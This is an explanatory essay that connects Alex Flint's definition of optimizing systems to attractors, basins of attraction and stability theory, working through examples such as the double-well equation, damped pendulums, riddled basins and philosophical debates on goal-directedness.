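# Attractors, Basins of Attraction and Stability Theory as the Formal Basis of Optimizing Systems

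## What is an optimizing system, and what are attractors, basins and stability?

An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to reach one of a small set of configurations from a wide range of starting points, even if it is disturbed along the way. Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term in 2020 in *The ground of optimization*. He wanted a single account of optimization that would fit both a computer program minimizing a function and a team of people putting up a building. He remarked that the result was very close to an existing mathematical concept, a dynamical system with attractors.

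A dynamical system is anything with a state that changes over time by a rule depending on that state. We can seldom write down solutions to the equations of such systems, so much of the theory is about where the solutions go in the long run. An attractor is, roughly, a set of states that nearby states move towards, and its basin of attraction is the region of states that move towards it. Stability theory, which goes back to a memoir that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, deals with the effects of small disturbances. The idea of an optimizing system is much newer and less settled. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, it still has no accepted formal definition.

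### Flint's definition and his examples

In Flint's words, an optimizing system "has a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations". He calls this set the target configuration set. The system must tend towards it from every configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and must keep doing so despite perturbations, though critics dispute whether this last condition adds anything to the others. Flint treats the thing being improved and whatever improves it as one closed physical system, and looks only at where that whole system goes, without looking for an optimizer inside it.

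His first example is a few lines of Python that compute the square root of two. The program starts with an estimate x of 1.0 and an objective function, (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero when x² equals 2. Each pass through a loop computes the slope of the objective, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the product from x. This method, called gradient descent, moves x downhill in small steps until the slope is almost zero, which takes roughly 1,300 passes.

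Flint considers what happens when somebody uses a debugger to overwrite x halfway through the computation. In most programs, changing a central variable this way causes a crash or a wrong answer. Here the next step starts from the new value, and the estimate moves back towards √2. The program recovers only from changes to x, not from changes to anything else in the computer.

Flint's other main example is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint for a house. Without further outside help, the contents evolve towards a configuration that includes a house matching the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a few walls, the builders put up new ones the next day. But if the atoms in the chamber were scrambled thoroughly enough, no builders would remain and the contents would no longer tend towards a house.

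A billiard table is not an optimizing system. Moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where they all come to rest, so no particular arrangement is a target. A capped bottle of water, which Daniel Filan raised as a case against earlier definitions, is not an optimizing system either. The water stays inside the bottle, but it stays in the same set of configurations in which it started, so it has not evolved towards a target.

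### States, trajectories and attractors

A pendulum, here a weight on a rigid rod that can turn full circle, can introduce most of the mathematical terms. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum hanging still and one swinging through the bottom have the same angle but different futures. The state space is the set of all such pairs. The law of motion gives the state's rate of change at each point in that space. For a frictionless pendulum of length l, the angular acceleration is −(g/l) sin θ, where θ is the angle from the downward vertical and g is the strength of gravity. A trajectory is the path through state space that follows from one starting state, such as the motion of a pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees.

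A fixed point is a state at which the rate of change is zero. The pendulum has two, one hanging straight down and one balanced exactly upright, both at rest, so a fixed point need not be a state where we would expect the system to end up. An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory leaves once inside. For example, the states of the frictionless pendulum with a given energy form an invariant set, because the motion conserves energy. The capped bottle gives another example.

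An attractor is an invariant set that nearby trajectories approach. The simplest case is a ball at rest at the bottom of a valley with friction. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories approach it. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, works out the basin for a pendulum so heavily damped, as if by molasses, that its inertia is negligible. The state is then just the angle x from the hanging position, which follows b dx/dt = −mgl sin x, where m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, l the length and b the friction coefficient. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −π and π approaches 0, so that interval is the basin of the hanging position. The upright positions at its two ends separate it from the neighbouring basins.

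These definitions are serviceable, but "attractor" has never had a single meaning. Milnor (1985) compared half a dozen definitions in *On the Concept of Attractor* and reported no agreement on which was most useful. Much of the disagreement concerns stability.

### Staying near and being approached

In ordinary speech, "stable" covers two properties that can occur separately. A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close. More exactly, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the point remains within ε of it for all later time. A fixed point is attractive if every trajectory that starts near enough converges to it as time goes to infinity. It is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attractive.

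The frictionless pendulum has the staying near without the approach. Its energy,

E = ½ml²(dθ/dt)² − mgl cos θ,

is constant along every trajectory, and the states with slightly more than the minimum energy form a small closed loop around the hanging position. A light tap therefore produces a small swing that never grows and never dies away. The hanging position is Lyapunov stable and attracts nothing. MathWorld's *Attractor* extends the point to conservative systems generally, which have no attractors.

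A satellite in orbit is much the same, and Flint rightly lists it among the systems that do not optimize. If it is nudged, it follows a different orbit, with no tendency to return. Later in the same essay he gives the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a closed loop that a system settles into. That looks like a mistake, since neighbouring orbits do not settle into the satellite's orbit.

When friction is added, the pendulum's energy changes at the rate −b(dθ/dt)², so it falls whenever the pendulum moves. At the end of each swing the velocity is zero and the energy stops falling, but only for an instant, because gravity sets the weight moving again. Energy can stay constant permanently only at the fixed points. Tedrake turns this observation into a proof using LaSalle's theorem. Under the theorem's mild conditions, a trajectory along which some energy-like function never rises converges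 to the largest invariant set on which the function stays constant. So the damped pendulum always comes to rest, and it does so at the bottom except on the rare trajectories that arrive exactly at the upright position. With friction, the hanging position is asymptotically stable.

Every trajectory can converge to the same fixed point even if some that start arbitrarily close to it first go far away. In Milnor's simplest example, a point moves round a circle in steps, always in the same direction, and the steps shrink to zero at one fixed point. A point that starts just before the fixed point creeps towards it, but one that starts just past it has to travel almost the whole way round the circle to approach it.

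A real machine can behave like this. Tedrake describes a motor controller that swings a pendulum up by adding energy when it has too little to reach the top and removing energy when it has too much. The controller brings the pendulum upright from almost any starting state. But a slight push at the top may swing the pendulum through a full circle before it returns, so engineers switch to a different controller near the top.

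Flint's definition concerns only where a system ends up, so the swing-up pendulum satisfies it, with a broad basin, one target state and recovery from pushes. Taken literally, the definition requires attraction but not Lyapunov stability. This is close to the 1964 usage of Auslander, Bhatia and Seibert, who, according to Milnor, called a set an "attractor" if nearby trajectories approach it and treated stability as a separate condition. Most later mathematicians included some form of stability in the definition of an attractor.

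### The square-root program as a double well

Flint's program moves in discrete steps. Each step changes x by −0.001 times the slope, so the change in x per unit of "time", if one step counts as 0.001 units, is minus the slope itself. Letting the step size shrink to zero gives a continuous flow:

dx/dt = −4x(x² − 2).

Two changes of unit tidy this up. Measure x in multiples of √2, by writing x = √2·y, and the equation becomes dy/dt = 8(y − y³). Then run the clock eight times faster, so that the 8 disappears. Renaming y as x leaves

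dx/dt = x − x³.

The number 1 now stands for √2 and −1 stands for −√2. Nothing about the long-run behaviour has changed.

The fixed points are the solutions of x − x³ = 0, namely −1, 0 and 1. Linearization tests the stability of each one by tracking a small deviation u from it. While u is small, its rate of change is roughly u times the slope of the right-hand side at the fixed point, so u grows exponentially if the slope is positive and shrinks exponentially if it is negative. The slope of x − x³ is 1 − 3x². At 0 the slope is 1, so small deviations grow like eᵗ and the point is unstable. At −1 and 1 the slope is −2, so small deviations shrink like e⁻²ᵗ and both points are asymptotically stable.

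The test gives no answer when the slope is zero, and it covers only the immediate neighbourhood of each point, without showing how far that neighbourhood extends. Lyapunov's direct method improves on both limitations, and it too works without solving the equation. It uses a function V that is zero at the fixed point and positive elsewhere in some region around it. If V never rises along any trajectory in the region, the point is Lyapunov stable, because a trajectory that starts at a low level of V cannot climb to a higher one. If V strictly falls everywhere in the region except at the point, the point is asymptotically stable. In either case V is called a Lyapunov function, like the energy of the damped pendulum above.

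For the present system the natural candidate is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

By the chain rule, the rate of change of V along a trajectory is the slope of V times the velocity, (x³ − x)(x − x³) = −(x − x³)², so V falls at every state except the three fixed points. The graph of V has two valleys, at −1 and 1, where V = −1/4, and a hump of height 0 between them, which is why the system is called a double well. V is Flint's objective in other units, since (x² − 2)² in the old scale equals 16V + 4 in the new one.

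Adding 1/4 to V gives (x² − 1)²/4, which meets Lyapunov's conditions at the point 1. On the positive numbers, this function is zero only at 1 and decreases along trajectories everywhere else, so 1 is asymptotically stable. By symmetry, so is −1. The function also gives the interval between 0 and √2 as an estimate of the basin of 1. States in this interval lie below the top of the hump at 0, and since V cannot rise, they cannot cross to the negative side.

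When x is above √2, V is higher than it is at the hump, so V alone no longer rules out a crossing. But x − x³ is negative for every x above 1, so a trajectory that starts there moves down towards the fixed point at 1 and cannot pass through it. The basin of 1 is therefore all the positive numbers, the basin of −1 is all the negative numbers, and 0 is the boundary between them.

This is one of the few nonlinear systems with an explicit solution, which lecture notes from the University of Michigan derive for a slightly more general equation. From a start x₀ other than 0,

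x(t)² = x₀² / ((1 − x₀²)e⁻²ᵗ + x₀²),

and x(t) keeps the sign of x₀. As t grows the exponential vanishes and x² tends to 1. The sign of the start therefore decides the outcome, a complication for Flint's remark that the first guess can be any number whatsoever.

In the debugger experiment, overwriting x is a displacement, a single push that moves the state and then stops. A state pushed from 1 to 0.2 returns to 1, but a state pushed from 1 to −0.2 settles at −1.

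### Flint's words and their counterparts

Flint equates his target configuration set with an attractor, but the two can differ. The law of motion alone determines a system's attractors. Flint chose the description "a house matching the blueprint", which covers an enormous number of arrangements of atoms, because people care about houses. A target set may also contain several attractors, since Flint allows a valley with many local minima and a tree with many possible full-grown shapes.

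The essay also uses "perturbation" loosely. Shifting a rolling ball changes its state. Turning the ball into a cube, another of Flint's cases, is more naturally a change in its law of motion, at least if the ball is modeled by its position and velocity.

Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target set. A robot that carries a vase to one spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers will send the vase elsewhere. A ball rolling into a valley generally is not. Retargeting can be described in dynamical terms in two ways. If the robot's memory counts as part of the state, as Flint's insistence on whole physical systems implies, then altering it moves the state from one basin into another. If the stored destination counts as a parameter, a quantity held constant while the state changes, then altering it moves the attractor. In the double-well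 system, a tiny displacement can switch the target only when the state is already close to 0. From 1, the displacement must be more than one unit.

| Flint's word | Nearest term in dynamics | Exact match? | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | State | Nearly | A state must fix the whole future, so it includes velocities; Flint often describes a configuration by arrangement alone |
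| Target set | Attractor | No | A target set may hold several attractors, and its description may come from human interests |
| Basin of attraction | Basin of attraction | Nearly | Flint requires the basin to be larger than the target set; in dynamics it is every start that leads to the attractor, with no condition on size |
| Perturbation | Displacement | No | Flint's cases also include changes to the law of motion |
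| Robustness | Distance from the state to the edge of the basin, in each direction | No | Flint also counts the number of directions in which the system can recover, and includes changes to the law of motion |
| Retargetability | Displacement into another basin, or a change of parameter | No | Dynamics has no single term for it, and Flint adds that the change must be microscopic |

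## Does the definition say more than that the system has an attractor?

Flint's definition includes a basin, a target smaller than the basin, and a tendency that survives perturbations. Every attractor has a basin, so anything the definition adds to "this system has an attractor" must come from the word "smaller" or the clause about perturbations.

### Four kinds of perturbation

Some critics regard the perturbation clause as redundant. The system tends towards the target from every state in the basin, so a push that leaves the state inside the basin cannot change where the system ends up. If the push moves the state outside, the definition no longer applies. On this view, Flint has restated the textbook notion of an attractor.

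The argument is correct for displacements. In the double-well system the velocity depends only on the present state, so a state pushed from 1 to 0.2 moves as if it had started at 0.2, which the basin of 1 includes. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of pushes.

It fails if the pushes never stop. Suppose somebody resets x to 0.2 once every unit of time. By the explicit solution, x climbs from 0.2 to about 0.49 before each reset, so it stays in the basin of 1 forever but never gets near 1.

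A lasting disturbance, such as a steady wind, can carry the state out of the basin of x = 1 without ever making it jump. A wind that subtracts a constant d from the velocity gives dx/dt = x − x³ − d. For positive x, the largest value of x − x³ is 2/(3√3), about 0.385. With d = 0.2, a state that starts at 1 settles at about 0.88. With d = 0.4, the velocity is negative at every positive x, so the state slides past 0 and settles at about −1.16. This can happen because the basin is defined for the undisturbed system, and the state follows a different equation while the wind blows.

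Random noise causes another problem because it can push the system out of the basin. In the usual Gaussian model the random kicks have no maximum size, and however weak the noise is, a run of kicks in one direction will eventually take x from 1 past 0. The system therefore tends towards 1 only for a time, and the basin alone does not determine how long.

An intervention can also change the law of motion. The double well can be written as dx/dt = ax − x³, where a has so far been 1. If a drops to 0.81, the attractors move to −0.9 and 0.9. If a drops to zero or below, every trajectory goes to 0, including that of a state that was at rest at 1 and was not itself disturbed.

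Flint seems to want to count changes to a system's dynamics as perturbations, since he considers turning a rolling ball into a cube. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) explicitly includes both accidents that change a system's state and accidents that change its dynamical rules. If Flint uses "perturbations" as broadly, his clause about them is not redundant, but it is incomplete because he does not specify which disturbances the system must survive, how strong they may be or how long they may last.

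### Counting the law as part of the state

There is a way to rescue the redundancy argument. Treat a as a second state variable that never changes by itself:

dx/dt = ax − x³, da/dt = 0.

A state is now a pair (x, a), so changing a displaces the state just as changing x does. Suppose the target is "x within 0.1 of 1". When a is positive, x tends to √a from every positive start. The basin of this target therefore consists of the pairs in which x is positive and a lies between 0.81 and 1.21. Changing a from 1 to 1.1 keeps the state in the basin, but changing it to 0.5 moves the state out. The perturbation clause again adds nothing to a description of the basin.

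However, the pair (1, 1) is no longer an attractor, because a state that starts at (1, 1.01) moves to about (1.005, 1.01) and stays there. Nearby trajectories now approach the curve x = √a, which contains (1, 1).

Flint's definition covers whole physical systems, so it requires this way of counting. A stray particle that flips a bit in the memory of his vase-carrying robot displaces the robot's state just as a shove does. The robot's basin is wide in some directions, because the robot can cope with many starting positions of the vase, but very thin in others, because many small changes to its code would stop it from working. The square-root program is the extreme case, with a basin that has almost no width in any direction except x.

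We can absorb lasting disturbances and noise in the same way, by adding the weather or the jostling air molecules to the system. The clause is therefore redundant if the system includes everything that could disturb it, but not otherwise. We choose where to draw that boundary, and readers of Flint's essay noticed that the choice can reverse the roles of the parts. If the system is a satellite with thrusters and the target is its intended orbit, drag from the thin upper atmosphere is a perturbation, and the thrusters correct it. If the system also includes the atmosphere, and the target is a heap of scrap on the Earth's surface, drag moves the system towards its target, and the thrusters are the perturbation.

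### How small must the target be?

For a large class of systems, attractors are smaller than their basins automatically. Imagine a cloud of starting states, each following its own trajectory. The divergence of the law of motion gives the rate at which the cloud's volume grows or shrinks, relative to its size. To calculate it, differentiate the velocity of each variable with respect to that variable and add up the results. The state of the damped pendulum is (θ, ω), where ω is the angular velocity. The velocities of these two variables are ω and −(g/l) sin θ − (b/ml²)ω, so the divergence is 0 − b/ml². A cloud of volume V₀ therefore has the volume

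V(t) = V₀e^(−bt/ml²)

after a time t. An attractor without superfluous states is a set that the motion carries exactly onto itself, so its volume cannot change. A finite volume that shrinks exponentially and also stays constant must be zero.

But the basin of an asymptotically stable attractor contains a neighbourhood of the attractor, so it has positive volume. The attractor of such a system is therefore smaller than its basin, and the requirement excludes none of these systems. The double-well system does not contract everywhere, since its divergence, 1 − 3x², is positive near 0. However, its attractors are single points, which also have zero length.

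The requirement starts to matter when somebody describes the target coarsely. "Within 0.1 of 1" is an interval of length 0.2, and Flint's house is a much coarser target. A coarse target can even fill its whole basin, as it does for the capped bottle, and Flint excludes the bottle for that reason.

Some readers found this free choice of basin arbitrary. For example, a sealed room might contain a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but never out. (A real cap like this would need a power supply, by the second law of thermodynamics.) The system is optimizing if the chosen basin includes arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, but not if it includes only those with all the water in the bottle, though the physics is identical. The mathematical definition of a basin removes this freedom. With the one-way cap, the basin has to include arrangements with water anywhere in the room, and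 with an ordinary cap it cannot.

Entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit the same overall description, is a harder case. An isolated gas tends towards high entropy from almost any starting state, but nearly all possible arrangements have high entropy. Flint concludes that this is at best a weak case of optimization. One could equally argue, as a reader did, that a process that brings almost every starting state into its target is a strong optimizer.

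The definition needs a measure of size to settle whether the target is small enough, and Flint does not supply one. It is unclear, for example, whether a target with just one state fewer than the basin qualifies. The ratio of target to basin would give a graded answer, but it depends on the scale. Suppose x in the double-well system can start anywhere between 0.01 and 100. The target from 0.9 to 1.1 takes up 0.2% of that range on a linear scale and 2.2% on a logarithmic one, and the law of motion gives no reason to prefer either scale.

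For mechanical systems, the standard measure in physics is volume in the space of positions and momenta, and the logarithm of this volume is closely related to entropy. Busseniers and colleagues similarly describe a goal as lowering entropy by making some states more probable than others. Without some such measure, requiring the target to be "smaller" than the basin rules out little beyond the case in which the two coincide.

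### The marble in the bowl

Philosophers had already discussed much of this. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow connected purposeful behaviour with negative feedback, in which a system responds to deviation from a reference state by reducing it. Their work helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later based a general account of goal-directedness on two properties, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths, and as persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course.

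Plasticity corresponds to a basin larger than its attractor, and persistence to Flint's perturbation clause. The redundancy argument partly applies here too, since a system that reaches an outcome from many starting positions will also reach it after a displacement. But Tugby also requires the system itself to make compensating changes.

When the concentration of water in a mammal's blood departs from about 90%, the kidneys change the rate at which they remove water and the muscles change the rate at which they release it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, accepts this as a genuine case of goal-directedness and then describes a marble in a bowl. The marble is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns if somebody pushes it, yet hardly anybody would credit it with a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium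 problem.

If the marble counts as goal-directed, then nearly every process does and the term is superfluous, as Nagel conceded in a passage that Bedau quotes. One could instead say that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up, which would suit Flint's example of the house. Bedau objects that goals would then depend on human beings existing, and that undiscovered organisms would have none. A marble also doesn't acquire a goal because someone cares where it ends up.

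Nagel's solution was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. He did not specify which variables, so Bedau tries several readings. If any two variables will do, the requirement excludes an ideal marble or pendulum but admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but admits a steel bob swinging above a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring that the forces also be coordinated excludes the steel bob, but also wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the water in the blood.

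Perhaps the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones. But in a working goal-directed system the restoring forces match the disturbances, so this requirement would rule out most genuine cases. Nagel therefore made an exception for a match that the system itself brings about, as in the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match comes from the construction of the machine, and the laws of nature alone do not guarantee it. But the marble's return also depends on construction, since nothing brings the marble back if the bowl is shattered.

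The last repair requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be "simple and direct". Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another, and the length of the band varies with the temperature, which depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The machine has no goal, even though these connections are indirect.

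These cases rely on intuition, and the failure of half a dozen conditions does not prove that all others would fail. Bedau has a better argument, which keeps the marble's dynamics fixed. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The marble moves as before, yet the organ has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. According to Bedau, the difference is that the marble's behaviour now benefits something.

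A defender of the dynamical approach could reply that the relevant system is now the whole animal, which has quite different dynamics. Bedau anticipates this reply, pointing out that a complicated solar system could also contain a marble in a bowl and no goal would appear. Complexity is therefore not enough to produce a goal, though some particular feature of an animal's dynamics might be.

Bedau's own answer is that equilibrium systems lack goals when their behaviour has no value for anything. By value he means benefit to something with interests, whatever third parties think. In this sense water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool needs a constant supply of it. Calculating basins will not show which things have interests, and Bedau does not offer a theory that would. Harmful machines are also a problem for his answer. Tugby cites Rosenblueth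 and Wiener's observation that a weapon could, against its designer's intentions, be organized in a way that directs it at innocent victims. Such a weapon would seem to be goal-directed whether or not anybody benefited.

The attractor view has its own difficulty with systems that fail to reach their goals. A machine with badly damped feedback may overshoot its target every time and never settle. We would normally say it was aiming at the target, but no trajectory converges there. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that consistently wounds its victims without killing them. If we identify the bird's goal by where its behaviour ends up, we get the wrong goal.

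### Which attractors are goals?

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, accepts that a goal is an attractor but adds a physical condition. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, he identifies goals with attractors that are far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a continuing supply of energy to stay there. He and Cliff Joslyn explain in *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system must act to reach and maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. For example, a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl without a supply of energy, but a heated room in winter cools down as soon as the heating stops.

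This condition depends on information that the equations may not contain. The law dx/dt = x − x³ could describe a bead sliding through syrup into one of two hollows, or a number that a computer updates on mains power. The attractors and basins are identical, but only the computer satisfies a condition about energy supply. The condition also seems to admit Bedau's whirlpool, which persists only while water flows through it and can form again after somebody stirs the bath. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a workshop paper on the origin of goals, proposes a stricter condition that would probably exclude the whirlpool. It requires a far-from-equilibrium system to also acquire reliable, history-dependent information about its environment and use that information to control its own survival.

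Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, worry instead that Heylighen's condition excludes too much. They study Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, each cell's value rises or falls according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some initial arrangements produce compact patterns that travel across the grid and keep their shape. The researchers blanked out parts of the grid so that no information from them reached the surrounding cells. They started four patterns from the centre of ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions, though nobody had designed them to.

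The explanation is that the attractor is a family of states with nearly the same shape and every possible position and heading. Cool and colleagues also placed a small blank patch on each part of a pattern's body. The pattern often regained its shape but left in a new direction. Its heading changed a lot only when it was heavily distorted during recovery, which suggests that the state had passed close to the edge of the basin. A bigger deviation would have destroyed the pattern or turned it into something else.

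Lenia has no obvious quantity corresponding to energy, so its patterns fail Heylighen's condition however they behave. Cool and colleagues would rather place all systems, including the ball in a bowl and Lenia's patterns, on one scale according to the geometry of their attractors and basins. They have not constructed such a scale, and they leave open whether geometry alone could support one. Bedau's absurd pendulum would be a good test because it might score highly.

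Another option is to count the marble as an optimizing system. According to *Defining optimization*, attractors represent optimizers, but extremely simple ones are poor examples because people care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. The interesting optimizers are agents. This conflicts with common sense about marbles, but that seems a minor problem if "optimizing system" is a technical term. The hard question then becomes what makes something an agent.

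Flint's critics propose that agents are distinguished by learning, which his definition leaves out. An agent, they argue, can steer towards an outcome in many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this distinction, pandemics and runaway global warming fall into the same category as agents, although they are different problems with different remedies.

Suppose dx/dt = su, where s is a constant equal to 1 or −1, and a controller that cannot observe s chooses u to bring x to 0. The rule u = −x works if s is 1 but drives x away from 0 if s is −1. No rule that depends only on x works in both cases, because wherever u pushes x towards 0 under one value of s, it pushes x away under the other. A controller with a memory can learn the sign of s by giving x a small trial push and recording which way x moves, and choose the sign of u accordingly. Then x tends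 to 0 from every start, whichever value s has.

If s and the controller's memory count as part of the state, the learning controller is also a system with an attractor, and its basin includes states under both possible laws of motion. Flint's definition allows such a basin but does not require one.

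## Which definition of an attractor fits a goal, and can a goal be a cycle or a chaotic set?

Milnor once spoke to a group of evolutionary biologists who objected strongly to the word "attractor" because it implied to them that a supernatural or teleological mechanism controlled the course of evolution. In *Attraction and Repulsion*, a chapter of his lecture notes, he answers that the word only describes where typical trajectories go. Mathematicians did not design their definitions of an attractor to describe goals, and the definitions differ in which sets they include. This matters for Flint's purposes because a system is sure to return to only some of these sets after a small push.

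### Three definitions

Asymptotic stability extends from a fixed point to a set if we measure the distance from a state to the nearest member of the set. A compact set A (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded one) is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and attractive, defined as for a fixed point but with this distance, and if the motion carries A exactly onto itself. The last condition means that every state in A leads to states in A and comes from a state in A.

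The condition that the flow carries A onto itself is easy to overlook. In the double-well system, the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 contains an attractor and meets the other two conditions, but it is not itself an attractor because the flow squeezes it into a smaller interval.

The American mathematician Charles Conley started from the surrounding region. In the version that Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2013), in *Lattice Structures for Attractors I*, give, a trapping region is a set U that trajectories never leave and that the motion carries, boundary included, into its own interior after some fixed time. The limit set of U is

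ω(U) = ⋂ₜ closure of {states that trajectories from U occupy at time t or later},

where the intersection runs over all t ≥ 0. An attractor is the limit set of a trapping region. For example, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is a trapping region in the double-well system, and its limit set is the single state 1. For compact sets this agrees with asymptotic stability. *Attraction and Repulsion* proves that a compact set is asymptotically stable exactly when it has a trapping region around it, and McGehee (1998), in *Attractors*, also equates the two notions.

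Milnor's 1985 definition of an attractor does not require stability. A closed set A is an attractor if the starting states whose trajectories converge to A have positive volume, and if no smaller closed set inside A attracts the same starting states, ignoring differences of zero volume. The attractor is minimal if no smaller closed set inside A attracts a positive volume of starting states. One advantage of this definition is that every smooth system on a compact space has at least one attractor.

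Conley's and Milnor's definitions give different attractors for the double well. Under Conley's definition, the non-empty attractors are {−1}, {1}, the pair {−1, 1} and the whole interval from −1 to 1. The interval counts because, however late the time, some trajectories that started close enough to 0 are still crossing it. Milnor's definition excludes the interval because the pair {−1, 1} attracts every starting point except 0.

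A more serious difference appears in a flow on a circle,

dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ.

This is the continuous counterpart of Milnor's circle with shrinking steps, and every trajectory ends at θ = 0. Substituting u = −cot(θ/2) turns the law into du/dt = 1, which gives

cot(θ(t)/2) = cot(θ₀/2) − t.

Suppose a push moves the state from 0 to 0.01 radians. The state reaches the opposite side of the circle after about 200 units of time and comes back to within 0.01 of the target after about 400. A push half as large makes the trip take twice as long.

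The point θ = 0 is an attractor under Milnor's definition because every trajectory converges to it. It is not an attractor under Conley's definition, because any neighbourhood of 0 includes angles slightly past it and, by the formula, trajectories from those angles together cover the rest of the circle at any late time. The limit set of the neighbourhood is therefore the whole circle, even though each individual trajectory converges to 0.

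*Unstable Attractors*, a study of networks of oscillators that send each other delayed pulses, defines a more extreme case than the example on the circle, where at least the states just before 0 stay near it. Almost every trajectory that starts close enough to an unstable attractor first leaves the attractor's neighborhood, and only some of these trajectories are sure to return.

### Riddled basins

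In the circle flow a pushed state always comes back eventually, but other Milnor attractors lack that guarantee. Alexander, Yorke, You and Kan described riddled basins in 1992. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) defines a basin as riddled if every state in it has states from another basin arbitrarily close to it.

For example, the state could be a pair (x, y) of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, x doubles and loses its whole-number part, while y falls to a quarter of its value if x was below 1/2 and doubles otherwise. Once y reaches 1, it stays there. In binary, each step deletes the first digit of x after the point, so the digits of the starting x determine, in order, whether y is quartered (0) or doubled (1).

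For a randomly chosen x the digits behave like fair coin flips, so y tends to shrink. Let p be the chance that y ever gets one doubling above its present value. Either the next digit is 1, or it is 0 and y must then make up three doublings:

p = 1/2 + p³/2.

The relevant solution is p ≈ 0.618. A start with y = 1/1024 is ten doublings short of 1, so its chance of ever getting there is 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The other 99.2% of starts at that height converge to y = 0, where x goes on moving chaotically. The segment y = 0 is an attractor by Milnor's criteria. (His definition assumes a continuous map, and this one jumps at x = 1/2, but Kan constructed a smooth map of a cylinder with two thoroughly intermingled basins.)

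For any successful start, keeping the first n digits of x and replacing the next 2n + 10 with ones changes x by less than 2⁻ⁿ. During the first n steps y falls no lower than 2⁻²ⁿ⁻¹⁰, and y then doubles with each one until it reaches 1. Since n can be as large as we like, an arbitrarily small displacement can move the state into the other basin.

The cause is that y shrinks along typical trajectories inside the attractor but grows along some exceptional ones. On the cycle 7/15, 14/15, 13/15, 11/15, y is divided by four once and doubled three times, so each circuit multiplies it by two. *Multifractal analysis of intermingled basins and blowout bifurcations* (2025) gives a general condition of this kind. Small deviations from the attractor must shrink on average for typical trajectories and grow for others, and the trajectories on which they grow must be dense in the attractor. According to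 Lai, Grebogi and colleagues (1996), riddling can arise when the chaotic attractor lies in an invariant subspace, as in systems with symmetry, and it begins when one unstable cycle inside the attractor, usually a short one, starts to repel nearby states out of the subspace.

Sommerer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, regards riddling as a more serious failure of prediction than ordinary chaos, because it prevents us from predicting which of several outcomes will occur, while chaos prevents us from predicting the exact state. Ordinary basins can also have fractal boundaries, but a state strictly inside an ordinary basin stays in that basin if the disturbance is small enough.

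### What a robust target needs

The harm from riddling depends on the source of the disturbance. In the example, a random displacement near the target is unlikely to send y to 1, and the risk goes to zero as y does. An opponent who can choose the direction and size of the push can do this with a tiny displacement. Persistent noise that keeps lifting y slightly above 0 will also send it to 1 eventually, because each lift gives it another small chance of climbing there.

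In the circle flow, the state returns to its target after any single displacement, but a lasting disturbance can keep it from settling there. Adding even a tiny positive constant d to the velocity gives 1 − cos θ + d, which is never zero, so the state goes round forever. With d = 0.0001, each circuit takes about 444 units of time, most of it spent near the old target.

A trapping region prevents both problems because it leaves a margin for disturbances. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the double-well velocity is 0.375 at the left end and −1.875 at the right, so it points inwards at both, and a disturbance that never exceeds 0.375 in size cannot carry the state out. *Attraction and Repulsion* shows that a compact trapping region remains one after any small enough change to the map, so its attractor cannot disappear or become much larger, though it can shrink. Milnor conjectured a partial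 converse, that any attractor that persists under small changes to the law of motion must be Lyapunov stable.

A robust target therefore needs Conley's definition rather than Milnor's. A coarse target set, such as "within 0.1 of 1", is a trapping region with the attractor inside it, whereas Flint equated the target set with the attractor. Separating the two is convenient in practice because, as Kalies and colleagues point out, attractors are not directly computable in general, but efficient algorithms can find the regions around them.

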